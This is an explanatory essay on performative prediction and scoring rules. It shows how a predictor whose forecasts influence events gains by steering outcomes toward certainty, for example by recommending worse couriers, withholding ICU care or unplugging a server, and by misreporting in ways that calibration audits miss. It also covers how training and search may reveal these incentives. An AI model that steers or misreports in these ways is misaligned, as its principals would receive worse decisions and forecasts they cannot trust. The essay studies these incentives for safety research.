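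A forecast can be accurate without causing its own accuracy. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point, but the sun would rise without it. Boeken and colleagues reserve the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a forecast that causes itself to be correct. In the bank-run example, we can't tell whether the 10% forecast is self-fulfilling in this sense, because the formula gives no probability of a run on a day when the newspaper prints no forecast.

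Boeken and colleagues also describe a case in which no forecast can be accurate. A forecaster states the probability of a large Covid-19 wave. If the forecaster states more than 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there is no wave. If the forecaster states 50% or less, the government does nothing and the wave comes. The outcome is still certain once the forecast is made, so its entropy is zero whatever the forecast. The expected score therefore depends only on the divergence between the forecast and the outcome. Under the log score, the forecaster minimises this divergence by stating exactly 50%, which scores −0.693 and is followed by a wave.

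A forecaster may also do better by making an accurate forecast slightly less accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers elections in which a confident forecast lowers the favorite's chance of winning because supporters don't bother to vote. In Chan's formula, a forecast of 50% leaves the candidate's chance unchanged, and a forecast of 100% lowers it to 50%. Suppose the chance is 80% if the forecaster has no effect. The only accurate forecast is then about 73%, with an expected log score of −0.579. If the forecaster publishes 68% instead, more supporters vote and the true chance is 76%. The expected score rises to −0.566 because understating the lead makes the election more lopsided. Chan also studies forecasts that pull the probability towards themselves, and there the forecaster gains by overstating the lead.

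Discussions of oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) often focus on self-fulfilling prophecies. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats these as part of a larger problem, which is that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never end in a fixed point. The Covid-19 and election examples support that view, because in both, a scored forecaster has a reason to influence events but no reason to make its own statement true.

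### How far "whichever outcome" holds

The log and Brier scores reward certainty equally for every outcome, but not all proper scoring rules do.

For any strictly proper rule and any accurate forecast p strictly between 0 and 1, every higher accurate forecast has a better expected score than p, or every lower one does. The expected score for stating p is a straight-line function of the true probability. If this line is level or slopes upward, stating p when the true probability is a higher value p′ scores at least as well as stating p when it is accurate. Stating p′ scores strictly better still, because the rule is strictly proper, so the accurate forecast p′ beats the accurate forecast p. If the line slopes downward, the same argument works for every lower forecast.

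In the bank-run example under the log score, the expected score for a stated 60% rises by 0.405 per unit of true probability, from −0.673 when the true probability is 60% to −0.551 when it is 90%. At 90%, an honest forecast has a higher expected score of −0.325.

So if there are several fixed points, the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this preference remains even under a rule they designed to keep reports close to accurate. A predictor scored by that rule would give a nearly accurate forecast about the bank, but it would still have an incentive to favor one fixed point over another.

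A rule is symmetric if its scores don't depend on which outcome carries which label, so that G(p) = G(1 − p) for a yes-or-no event. Under a symmetric strictly proper rule, the accurate forecast further from 50% always has the higher expected score. If p′ is further from 50% than p, then p lies strictly between p′ and 1 − p′, so it is a weighted average of the two. Since G is strictly convex, G(p) is below the same weighted average of G(p′) and G(1 − p′). Those two values are equal by symmetry, so G(p) is below G(p′). All such rules therefore rank accurate yes-or-no forecasts the same way.

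Scoring rules can disagree about which situation is less uncertain when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose that in one situation the parcel arrives on Friday with probability 0.7, Saturday with 0.15 or Monday with 0.15, and in another it is equally likely to arrive on Friday or Saturday and cannot arrive on Monday. The expected log score is higher in the second situation, at −0.693 against −0.819. The expected Brier score, summed over the three days, is higher in the first, at −0.465 against −0.5. Each rule rewards reducing uncertainty by its own measure.

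For any number of outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring fixed point is never a mixture of the others. Suppose a forecast of equal chances for all three days is accurate, and so are three forecasts that each give a different day 0.8 and the other two 0.1. Equal chances can't score best, because that forecast is the average of the other three. By convexity, G at the average is below the average of the three G values, so at least one of the three forecasts scores higher. The theorem rules out only such mixtures. Neither of the two parcel distributions in the last paragraph is a mixture of the other, so either can score higher, depending on the scoring rule.

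Asymmetric rules can reward making a particular outcome more likely. Let G(p) = p², which is strictly convex and so defines a strictly proper rule. It rises all the way from 0 to 1, so an honest predictor always prefers the event to be more likely. Gneiting and Raftery's formula gives a score of 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. These are the Brier scores plus one point whenever the event occurs, a bonus that leaves honest reporting optimal for a predictor without influence. Choosing G(p) = (1 − p)² moves the bonus to the other outcome.

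| Accurate forecast of a bank run | Log score | Brier score | Brier score plus a point if the run happens | Brier score plus a point if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.325 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | −0.673 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If the bonus goes to the good outcome, the newspaper's predictor scores higher by forecasting that the bank is safe than by making either of the other two accurate forecasts, so nobody has to forbid it from influencing readers. But the rule's designer must know in advance which outcome is good. That is easy for a bank run and much harder for, say, next year's exchange rate. With a symmetric rule, the designer doesn't have to make this decision, but it is left to the predictor.

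The bonus gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't remove the reward for less uncertainty. In the parcel example, with one extra point if the parcel arrives on Friday, the predictor's expected score is 0.09 if it does nothing and 0.81 if it sends the taxi, so it sends the taxi. If it can't, it still gains by having the lots drawn early, which gives an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30. That is 0.21 more than doing nothing, the same gain as under the plain Brier score.

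A smaller bonus may not give the predictor a reason to make arrival more likely. With a bonus of half a point, a predictor that puts the chance of arrival below 25% still gains by lowering it. Under the log score, no finite bonus is large enough for every case, because the slope of G falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. With a bonus of one point, for example, the predictor gains by raising the chance of arrival slightly only if that chance is already above 27%.

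### Which certainty the predictor ends up with

Since a symmetric rule pays the same whichever outcome is certain, the choice between outcomes has to rest on something else, usually cost. That is why the free phone call was a better deal than the 40-euro taxi. The photographer chose daytime for a similar reason. If she had declared nights and worked them whatever the weather, she would have earned the same payment of 10 but averaged 1.8 from the work itself instead of 8.

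A predictor may favor one outcome when its influence is small and the opposite outcome when its influence is large. Suppose a predictor forecasts whether a web server will be running at noon, and the current chance is 90%. If it can change that chance only slightly, it does best by helping the engineers. Raising the chance to 95% adds 0.127 to its expected log score, while lowering it to 85% subtracts 0.098. If it has more influence, it can approach certainty in either direction. Months of careful repairs might raise the chance to 99.9%, for a gain of 0.317, but unplugging the server gives a gain of 0.325. An observer who had seen only the small interventions would think that the predictor valued a working server.

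That suggests a way to tell the motives apart. If repairs become expensive and unplugging becomes free, someone who wants the server to run will still want that, but a predictor that wants a high score will switch to unplugging it. Likewise, after stating 70%, a predictor that wants a high score will try to push the event to 100%, while one that wants its published forecasts to be accurate won't. A single action can't settle the question, because the parcel going down the queue is consistent with all of these motives.

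A predictor also has to find a near-certain outcome before it can choose it. *Predicting perverse donors* discusses AI systems that can act only through their predictions. It says that whether such a system would steer people into very unusual behaviour depends on how strongly an unusual prediction confirms itself compared with a mundane one, and on whether the system can explore well enough to find the unusual prediction. The bank-run formula shows how much exploration can matter. The best-scoring figure to print is about 97%, but a predictor that tries only figures close to its last one, and keeps whichever scores better, gets there only if it starts above about 52%. If it starts lower, it settles at roughly 5%, and the bank is probably safe.

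## Does the predictor still report what it believes?

The bank-run forecast with the best expected log score, about 97%, differs slightly from what the predictor believes. If a forecast affects the outcome, a predictor can often make the outcome more certain by misstating its belief, and the scoring penalty for a small misstatement is very small. If somebody uses the forecast to choose between actions, even a large misstatement may carry no penalty.

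### When the forecast decides what somebody does

Suppose a firm can send a parcel with one of two couriers. Courier A delivers on time with probability 0.5 and courier B with probability 0.25. The firm doesn't know these probabilities, so it asks a predictor for both and uses the courier with the higher forecast. It then scores only that courier's forecast, because nobody learns how the other courier would have done.

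| Stated for A | Stated for B | Courier the firm uses | True chance of arriving on time | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | 0.25 | −0.703 |

The predictor scores best by understating how good courier A is, so the parcel goes with the worse courier. The numbers come from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010), which introduced this problem. With their score, a base-10 logarithm plus one, the false report gets 0.756 and the honest one about 0.70. Boeken and colleagues rework the example with the Brier score and get about −0.19 for the false report and −0.25 for the honest one.

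The last row of the table shows why the predictor lies about courier A. It could also get courier B chosen by overstating B, but the firm would test that false forecast, and the predictor's expected score would fall by the full divergence. Lying about the courier that the firm doesn't use has no effect on the score. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about the actions that somebody may take, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the others. The forecast in the second row is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong.

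A firm that audits its predictor will therefore find nothing wrong. The predictor gives courier B a 25% chance of punctual delivery for each of 100 parcels, and about 25 arrive on time, so its forecasts are calibrated. But about 25 more parcels would have arrived on time with courier A.

The predictor doesn't always gain by lying. Under a symmetric rule such as the log or Brier score, its expected score is higher for whichever action has a chance of success further from 50%. With two actions, that is the worse one exactly when their chances of success add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.75, so the predictor lies. If courier A were on time 90% of the time, the sum would be 1.15 and the predictor would score best by being honest. The problem is therefore worst when every option is likely to fail, which may be when a principal most needs advice.

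With more than two actions, the predictor steers the principal to either the best or the worst, because its expected score is a convex function of the chance of success and so is highest at one end of the range. Suppose five couriers have on-time chances of 5%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. If the predictor reports honestly, the firm chooses the 60% courier and the predictor's expected score is −0.673. If the predictor reports chances below 5% for the four better couriers, the firm chooses the 5% courier and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.199.

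Othman and Sandholm also prove that if the principal always takes the action with the highest stated chance of success, a scoring rule rewards honesty only if the honest-report score G rises with the probability of success all the way from 0 to 1. If G were higher at some lower probability than at a higher one, the predictor would gain by steering a principal who had actions with those two probabilities to the worse one. If G rises throughout, honesty is best, because a predictor that steers the principal to some action can't expect more than G at that action's true chance of success, and an honest report already earns G at the highest chance available.

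No symmetric rule has this property, because G is then the same for a 25% chance and a 75% chance. The Brier score with an extra point for success has it, since G is then p². In the courier example, this rule gives 0.25 for honesty and 0.0625 for understating courier A. But as with the bank run, the designer has to say in advance which outcome is good, and Hudson considers this a serious difficulty.

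### Actions with many possible outcomes

Even a bonus for good outcomes doesn't fully fix the rule if an action has more than two possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal who asks for a recommended action and a forecast of what will happen if she takes it. She follows the recommendation and then scores the forecast.

Their example of what goes wrong uses a rescaled Brier score, equal to twice the probability stated for the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast of the bad action scores 2 − 1 = 1. An honest forecast of the best action scores 2/m − 1/m = 1/m, which is 0.1 with ten outcomes. The predictor therefore recommends the bad action, however bad it is and however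 good the alternative. Its forecast of the bad action is perfectly accurate, so only its recommendation is dishonest.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no scoring rule can both secure the best recommendation and strictly reward a full, accurate forecast of what follows from it. Besides the recommendation itself, the rule can strictly reward accuracy about only one feature of the outcome, its expected value to the principal. (It can also reward forecasts of events that the recommendation doesn't affect.)

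A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a project can earn a firm 0, 50 or 100 euros, and the firm cares only about its average profit. The cautious plan earns 50 euros for certain, and the bold plan earns 0 or 100 with equal chances, so the firm is indifferent between them. If the rule gave an honest forecast of the cautious plan a higher score, the predictor would still recommend that plan when it became slightly less profitable, although the firm would then prefer the bold one. So honest forecasts of the two plans must get the same score, and so must honest forecasts of every mixture of them, since each mixture also earns 50 euros on average. G is therefore flat along the line between the two plans, and the predictor isn't penalised for misreporting along it. For example, if the truth is the cautious plan, a predictor that reports a half-and-half mixture of the two loses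 nothing.

The limit does not apply when the only outcomes are success and failure, because the average value then determines the probability of success. This is why the Brier score with a bonus can reward a fully accurate forecast for each courier, but no similar rule can do so for the firm's three possible profits.

### A forecast that triggers treatment

In the courier example, the firm asks about each action separately. Hudson describes a case in which the decision depends on a single number. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

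| Stated chance of dying | Extra care? | True chance of dying | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | −1.471 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.441 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | −1.059 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −1.863 |

No accurate forecast exists. Any figure up to 70% leaves the patient without extra care and a 90% chance of dying, and any higher figure brings the chance down to 20%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger treatment. Out of every 100 such patients, about 90 die instead of 20. (As Hudson notes, a model trained by gradient descent, which adjusts it step by step toward the outcomes it sees, would not settle at 70% but would swing back and forth across the threshold.)

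The result depends on how accurate the report is as well as how predictable the outcome is. Suppose extra care saved every patient. Survival under that care would be certain, so the entropy would be zero, but the predictor would still state 70%. To trigger the care it would have to state more than 70%, and that forecast would score worse than −1.2 when nobody died. Because of the threshold, the predictor can get the predictable outcome only by making a badly wrong report, and the divergence outweighs the gain in certainty.

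The hospital might try to avoid the trap by asking for two forecasts of mortality, one with extra care and one without, and giving extra care if it has the lower figure. The predictor then faces the same conflict as with the couriers. If it honestly reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital gives extra care and the expected score is −0.500. If it reports 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it, the hospital withholds extra care and the expected score is −0.325. The false forecast is never tested, because no patient of this type receives extra care. Misreporting gives the better expected score here because the two chances of survival, 10% and 80%, add up to less than 1. If extra care brought mortality below 10%, they would add up to more than 1 and the predictor would do best to report honestly.

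### Trading accuracy for certainty

Misreporting doesn't require a threshold or a choice between actions. It also pays when the forecast moves the probability smoothly and only a little.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and a high forecast makes some readers hurry to buy tickets. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the true probability of a sellout is f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two, so the slope of f, which measures the newspaper's influence, is 0.2. The only accurate forecast is 80%, since f(0.8) = 0.8.

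| Stated p | True probability f(p) | Entropy | Divergence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0 | −0.1600 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.1539 | 0.0016 | −0.1555 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.1476 | 0.0064 | −0.1540 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.1411 | 0.0144 | −0.1555 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.1344 | 0.0256 | −0.1600 |

The newspaper scores best by printing 90%, although it knows that the concert will then sell out with probability 82%. (With 1 added to every score, printing 90% scores 0.846 and the honest report scores 0.840.) Even printing 100% scores no worse than the honest report.

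A small enough overstatement always improves the expected score here. Printing 81% instead of 80% raises the true probability to 80.2% and lowers the entropy by 0.0012. The prediction is then off by 0.8 percentage points, which adds a divergence of only 0.000064, the square of that error. As the error grows, the divergence grows with its square, while the entropy falls roughly in proportion to it. Beyond 90%, raising the prediction further adds more divergence than it removes entropy.

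The same balance gives a formula for any smooth proper rule. With Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, the expected score of printing p is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p), where G′ is the slope of G. Differentiating this with respect to p gives

G′(p) f′(p) − G″(p)(p − f(p)).

The first term is the gain from moving the truth, and the second is the cost of moving further away from it. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the two are equal, so

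p − f(p) = G′(p) f′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the misreport, the gap between what the predictor states and what it believes. G′(p) measures how much the predictor gains as the outcome becomes more likely, f′(p) is the predictor's influence on the outcome's probability, and G″(p) measures how heavily the scoring rule penalizes a gap. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this equation for any number of outcomes.

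Under the Brier score, the right side equals (p − 0.5) f′(p), the report's distance from 50% times its influence. For the concert this is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, the gap between 90% and 82%. The predictor exaggerates if the audience reacts to a higher forecast in a way that makes the event more likely, and understates if the reaction makes it less likely. In the second case f′ is negative, as in Chan's elections, where supporters of a clear favorite stay at home.

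Under the log score the right side is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)) f′(p). With the same influence of 0.2, the two rules lead to these reports:

| Only accurate forecast | Best report, Brier score | True probability after it | Best report, log score | True probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 60.6% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% | 85.5% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% | 93.9% | 90.8% |
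| 99% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The Brier score produces larger errors in percentage points than the log score. With this much influence, it leads the predictor to claim certainty whenever the accurate forecast is 87.5% or more. The log score never does this while the other outcome remains possible, because assigning zero probability to an outcome that occurs scores minus infinity. For yes-or-no events, the misreport can reach half the influence under the Brier score. Under the log score, Oesterheld and colleagues find numerically that it peaks at about 0.22 times the influence, when the report is 82.4%.

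The log score's errors can look misleadingly small in percentage points when an outcome is nearly certain, though. In the bottom row, the predictor puts the chance that the concert doesn't sell out at about 0.4%, while the true chance is about 0.9%. An insurer relying on that prediction would underestimate the risk of poor sales by about half. When Oesterheld and colleagues measure errors by the odds instead of the probability, the log score's errors stay large for events with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

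Readers who knew the scoring rule and the newspaper's influence could undo the exaggeration, and read 90% as 82%. But that requires knowing f, and Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the predictor knows f and the principal doesn't, which seems the usual situation. Under the Brier score some of the information is also lost for good. A printed 100% may mean any true probability from 90% upwards. (Readers who discounted the printed figure would also react to it differently, and that would change f.)

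The incentive to misreport weakens quickly as the forecast's influence falls. If the slope is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the best report for the concert under the Brier score is 81.7%, when the true probability is 80.1%. The misreport is a fifth of its former size, and the gain from it falls from 0.006 to 0.00025. At 100 euros per unit of score, the gain per forecast falls from 60 cents to 2.5 cents. A human forecaster with a reputation to protect would hardly bother to misreport for that, but a procedure that picks the highest-scoring report would still pick the false one.

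### How often the best report is false

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the concert example can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any forecast p* that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is some f for which p* is the only accurate forecast and yet another report scores higher. Under each such f, changing the forecast changes the true probabilities by a smaller amount, so the result doesn't depend on an audience that overreacts.

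The proof starts from an imaginary audience that makes every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. All forecasts are then accurate, and because G is strictly convex, some forecast p′ has a higher honest-report score than p*. The proof then makes the audience's response slightly weaker, so that the truth ends up slightly closer to p* than the forecast. Only p* is now exactly accurate, but p′ is almost accurate and, if the change is small enough, keeps most of its advantage.

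The result holds even for a forecast of 50% under the Brier score, where G′ is zero and a small misreport gains nothing. Suppose that 50% is the only accurate forecast and that the influence is 0.9. If the newspaper prints 100%, the true probability becomes 95% and the newspaper's expected score is −0.05, compared with −0.25 for the honest forecast.

A second theorem from Oesterheld and colleagues covers typical cases. If f is drawn at random from a smooth family of functions, the probability that the best-scoring report is also accurate is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability. The formula for the misreport shows why. For a yes-or-no event, the best report can be accurate only if G′(p) f′(p) is zero at the fixed point. Either the fixed point must be at the lowest point of G, which is 50% for a symmetric rule, or the forecast's influence must be zero there. A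 random draw almost never meets either condition.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is. It also leaves out the ordinary case in which the forecast has no influence, because a function drawn at random from such a family is almost never flat everywhere. The result is best read to mean that once a forecast has some influence, the predictor will report exactly what it believes only by coincidence.

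Separate theorems limit the size of the error. For any smooth strictly proper rule, and any number of outcomes, the misreport is at most the forecast's influence times the steepness of G, divided by the curvature of G, all measured at the report. This limit has the same form as the earlier formula. If f always moves the truth by less than the forecast moves, the distance between the best report and the accurate forecast is also limited, to the limit on the misreport divided by (1 minus the largest influence). In the concert example the misreport is 0.08 and the influence is 0.2, so the best report can be at most 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 from the accurate forecast, and the actual distance is exactly 0.1.

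The second limit becomes useless as the influence approaches 1. In one response that Oesterheld and colleagues plot, the true probability is 2.4% when the forecast is 0, rises by 0.97 points for every point in the forecast until both reach 80%, and then stays at 80%. The only accurate forecast is 80%. Under the Brier score, however, the best report is 0, which leads to a true probability of 2.4% and an expected score of −0.024, against −0.16 for honesty. This report is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, so a check of the forecaster's accuracy would reveal almost nothing, even though the report has moved the event from likely to very unlikely.

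### How large the errors are in simulations

To see how large the errors are in less extreme cases, Oesterheld and colleagues computed the reports that get the best Brier score in many simple worlds where the truth depends linearly on the forecast. For yes-or-no events, they varied the influence from 0 to 1 and the accurate forecast from 0% to 100%. Up to an influence of 0.5, the largest misreport equals the theoretical limit.

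The best report can be furthest from the true probability when the influence is 0.5. Above 0.5, the best report under the Brier score is always 0% or 100%. At exactly 0.5 the same is true unless the accurate forecast is 50%, in which case every report has the same expected score. If the influence is 0.5 and the accurate forecast is 51%, the best report is 100%, and the event then happens with probability 75.5%. At higher influence the gap shrinks, because the audience's response brings the true probability closer to the exaggerated report. With an influence of 0.9 and the same accurate forecast, the best report is still 100%, but the true probability is about 95%.

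They then turned to questions with five possible outcomes. Each world was a random five-by-five table, and each column gave the true distribution that would follow if the predictor named one particular outcome as certain. For a less confident forecast, the true distribution was the average of the columns, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 worlds and kept 948, dropping the 52 in which the search for the best report took more than two minutes.

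The average misreport in the 948 worlds was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the stated and true distributions. Shifting about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives the same distance. A quarter of the misreports were below 0.042, half were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. On average the best report lay 0.152 from the fixed point, so the predictor was changing the outcome probabilities as well as misreporting them.

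Most real settings probably respond less to predictions than these worlds do. The paper's fitted line implies that influence averaged about 0.56, measured in the direction in which the truth responds most. A weather forecast has nothing like that effect on the weather, and a published economic forecast probably has much less effect on the economy. The misreport shrinks roughly in proportion to influence, so the average of 0.100 applies better to predictors whose audience listens closely than to forecasting in general. The 52 missing worlds may also differ from the rest, because the best report was hardest to find in them.

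The misreport correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal chances (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). The formula for the misreport gives a reason. Under the Brier score, G is steeper farther from equal chances, so a predictor gains more from a given influence when one outcome is already more likely.

### When the forecast can't change the probabilities

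In the concert example, the forecast changes the probability of the event it describes. One might hope to restore honesty by asking only for probabilities that the forecast can't change. Boeken and colleagues suggest conditional forecasts for this reason. The predictor states what will happen given some later event A, such as a policy or a choice of route. The forecast can affect A, but it can affect the outcome only through A. An accurate forecast then always exists. In their Covid-19 example, the government's response makes any single forecast about a wave wrong, but the forecasts "no wave with social distancing" and "a wave without it" are both true.

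Their impossibility theorem shows that this isn't enough to make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose a ferry company runs one crossing a day, on either a calm route or a rough one. Ferries are on time with probability 0.9 on the calm route and 0.5 on the rough route, regardless of the forecasts. The company asks a predictor for both probabilities and scores the forecast for the route it uses. It wants its crews to practise in difficult conditions, so it uses the calm route only if the forecast for that route is 80% or lower.

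If the predictor honestly states 90% for the calm route, the company uses the rough one, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the predictor states 80% instead, the company uses the calm route. The entropy is then 0.09 and the divergence 0.01, so the expected score is −0.10. The predictor scores better by misreporting because its report is only slightly less accurate and the outcome is much easier to predict.

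The predictor could lie about courier A without lowering its score because the firm never tested that forecast. Here the company tests the false forecast every day, and the predictor still scores higher than it would with an honest one. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the scoring rule isn't even observationally proper, because the best-scoring report is wrong about the route the company uses.

The theorem applies to any scoring rule under which some false forecast of a predictable situation scores better than the true forecast of a more uncertain one. The log and Brier scores meet this condition, as does the Brier score with a bonus for good outcomes, which worked for the couriers. For each such rule, Boeken and colleagues construct a world in which the predictable situation arises only if the predictor states one particular false forecast, so that forecast scores best. The construction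 is artificial, but the ferry company's preference for difficult crossings is a less contrived example of the same effect.

Choosing at random some of the time doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the ferry company follows its practice rule on half of all days and tosses a coin to decide on the rest. An honest predictor then has an expected score of −0.21, while one that states 80% has an expected score of −0.1375. The theorem covers cases like this, where each action always has some chance of happening.

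The result applies to scoring rules that have to work in every world of this kind, so honesty can still be the best strategy in some of them. If the ferry company used the route with the higher forecast, the two chances of being on time would add up to 1.4 and the predictor would do best to tell the truth. Boeken and colleagues recover honest forecasts by fixing how the principal will act on a forecast, or by scoring with an estimate of the divergence alone. But a principal who uses an ordinary proper rule and doesn't know how her organization will react to a forecast can't tell from the rule whether the predictor has a reason to lie.

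## Which predictors would act on the incentive, and how far would they go?

An incentive to lie, or to make the world more predictable, has no effect unless the predictor responds to it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance, and *revealed* if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would adopt the behavior more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Under a proper scoring rule, the incentive to make outcomes more predictable is present for any predictor with some influence over them. Whether it is revealed depends on how the predictor came to produce its forecasts, which for a machine-learning model mostly means how its developers trained it.

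### What training on outcomes rewards

Developers train most forecasting models by gradient descent. After each forecast, the training program calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly higher or lower, then adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score. Suppose the model is trained on a record of a concert that sold out last year. Under the Brier score, a forecast of p earns −(1 − p)², so the program pushes p upwards. The forecast cannot affect ticket sales for a past concert, so a model that could influence audiences would score no better on this record than one that could not. Treutlein and Hudson therefore expect that a model trained only on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes.

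Gradient descent also leaves out the predictor's real influence on the outcome. In the concert example, printing p makes the probability of a sellout f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. Suppose the newspaper's model is trained on each concert after it takes place. Let y be 1 if the concert sold out and 0 if it didn't. The slope of the score in p is 2(y − p), which averages 2(f(p) − p). This slope is computed with y held fixed, so it omits the effect of p on y.

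| Printed p | True probability | Average push from gradient descent | True slope of the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.32 | −0.12 |

Gradient descent comes to rest at 80%, the accurate forecast, even though printing a little more would raise the expected score.

Programmers call this a stop-gradient. When the program computes a slope, it treats some quantity as constant even though that quantity depends on the number being adjusted. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under any smooth proper rule, the stop-gradient removes the first term of the slope derived earlier, G′(p) f′(p) − G″(p)(p − f(p)), and with it the gain from changing the true probability. If G curves upwards everywhere, the remaining term is zero only at a fixed point, where p = f(p).

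When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the model reaches, as it did for the newspaper that printed each day's measured probability of a bank run. Entropy doesn't affect which one it reaches, so a model can settle on an accurate forecast of 50% even if 95% would also be accurate.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that a forecast converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point, the influence there is below 1, and the training steps are small.

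Anyone who grades a predictor by its regret faces a similar choice. Regret is the gap between the predictor's total score and the total that a better-informed adviser would have earned. If the adviser forecasts the outcomes that actually occurred, Oesterheld and colleagues prove under mild conditions that the predictor's average regret goes to zero if and only if its forecasting errors do. If the adviser is instead scored on the outcomes that its own advice would have caused, only the highest-scoring forecast has no regret.

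### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that this model brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is scored on the outcomes it brings about itself. Retraining a stable model on data collected after its deployment gives back the same model. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

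Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on an observed feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's forecast, with strength ε. Setting μ = 0.24 and ε = 0.2 reproduces the numbers in the concert example. The stable forecast is then 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε), or 80%, and the optimal one is 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε), or 90%. A model that ignored its influence would forecast 74%.

Many organizations retrain their models on data that earlier versions helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the influence is mild and the loss function is well behaved. A stable model can still do harm. In their credit example, a bank rates an applicant as risky, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining won't correct the rating, because it has become accurate. The bank's model had no incentive to make its rating come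 true.

### Models that search for a good forecast

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to optimize its influence without its developers intending it. The model might choose its forecasts by an internal search. Something other than gradient descent might select between models. A model trained on historical data might generalize badly once it can influence events. Or developers might build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

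An internal search compares candidate forecasts by the score the model predicts for each. Training on records doesn't discourage this search, because the honest forecast has the highest expected score on a record. But if the predicted scores also account for each forecast's effect on ticket sales, the same search returns 90%.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an engineer argues that a general-purpose prediction system's answer to a question isn't really separate from the observation it expects. Asking how likely the observation is, given the prediction, then amounts to asking how likely an event is given that same event. On this view, every self-fulfilling prophecy is a correct answer, and something has to determine which one the system gives.

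John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, objected that a predictor need not model its own influence. He compared learning algorithms to Cartesian dualists, since they process data about themselves like any other data. The system's model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but nothing identifies that machine as itself. Nor can the system use its prediction as an input, because it hasn't made the prediction yet. Maxwell contrasted this with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued, realizes that saying so would make investors sell, and looks for something to write that will still be true after readers react. He saw no reason why a predictor would take this extra step by default.

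The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that training favors simple models, and that a predictor that has to represent itself is simpler if it stores its forecasting procedure only once. It can then use the same copy to make forecasts and to represent itself in its picture of the world. Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically know its own code, just as people don't understand neurology because they have brains, and the two didn't settle the question.

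Lukas Finnveden replied that a system trained on a fixed set of records would probably be a dualist. But if developers let it make forecasts about the real world and then scored it on what followed, he argued, training would favor versions that accounted for their own effect. Maxwell conceded that he had been thinking only of the first case. Finnveden also noticed that ordinary gradient descent complicates his own argument because it assumes that the data stay constant, which is the same stop-gradient as before.

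Vanessa Kosoy showed that a forecaster unaware of its influence can still drift towards certainty. Suppose a system predicts A or B at random, in proportion to how often it has seen each. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. Each failure of A makes the system more likely to predict B, and B never fails, so the system eventually predicts B every time. The effect is weaker if both predictions sometimes fail. If B came true only 98% of the time, the system would settle at predicting A two-thirds of the time.

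Maxwell later described more cases in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If operators keep asking the same question, and the system sees its last answer and their reaction each time, it can reach a fixed point step by step. Two systems with no self-knowledge can do the same by learning of each other's forecasts.

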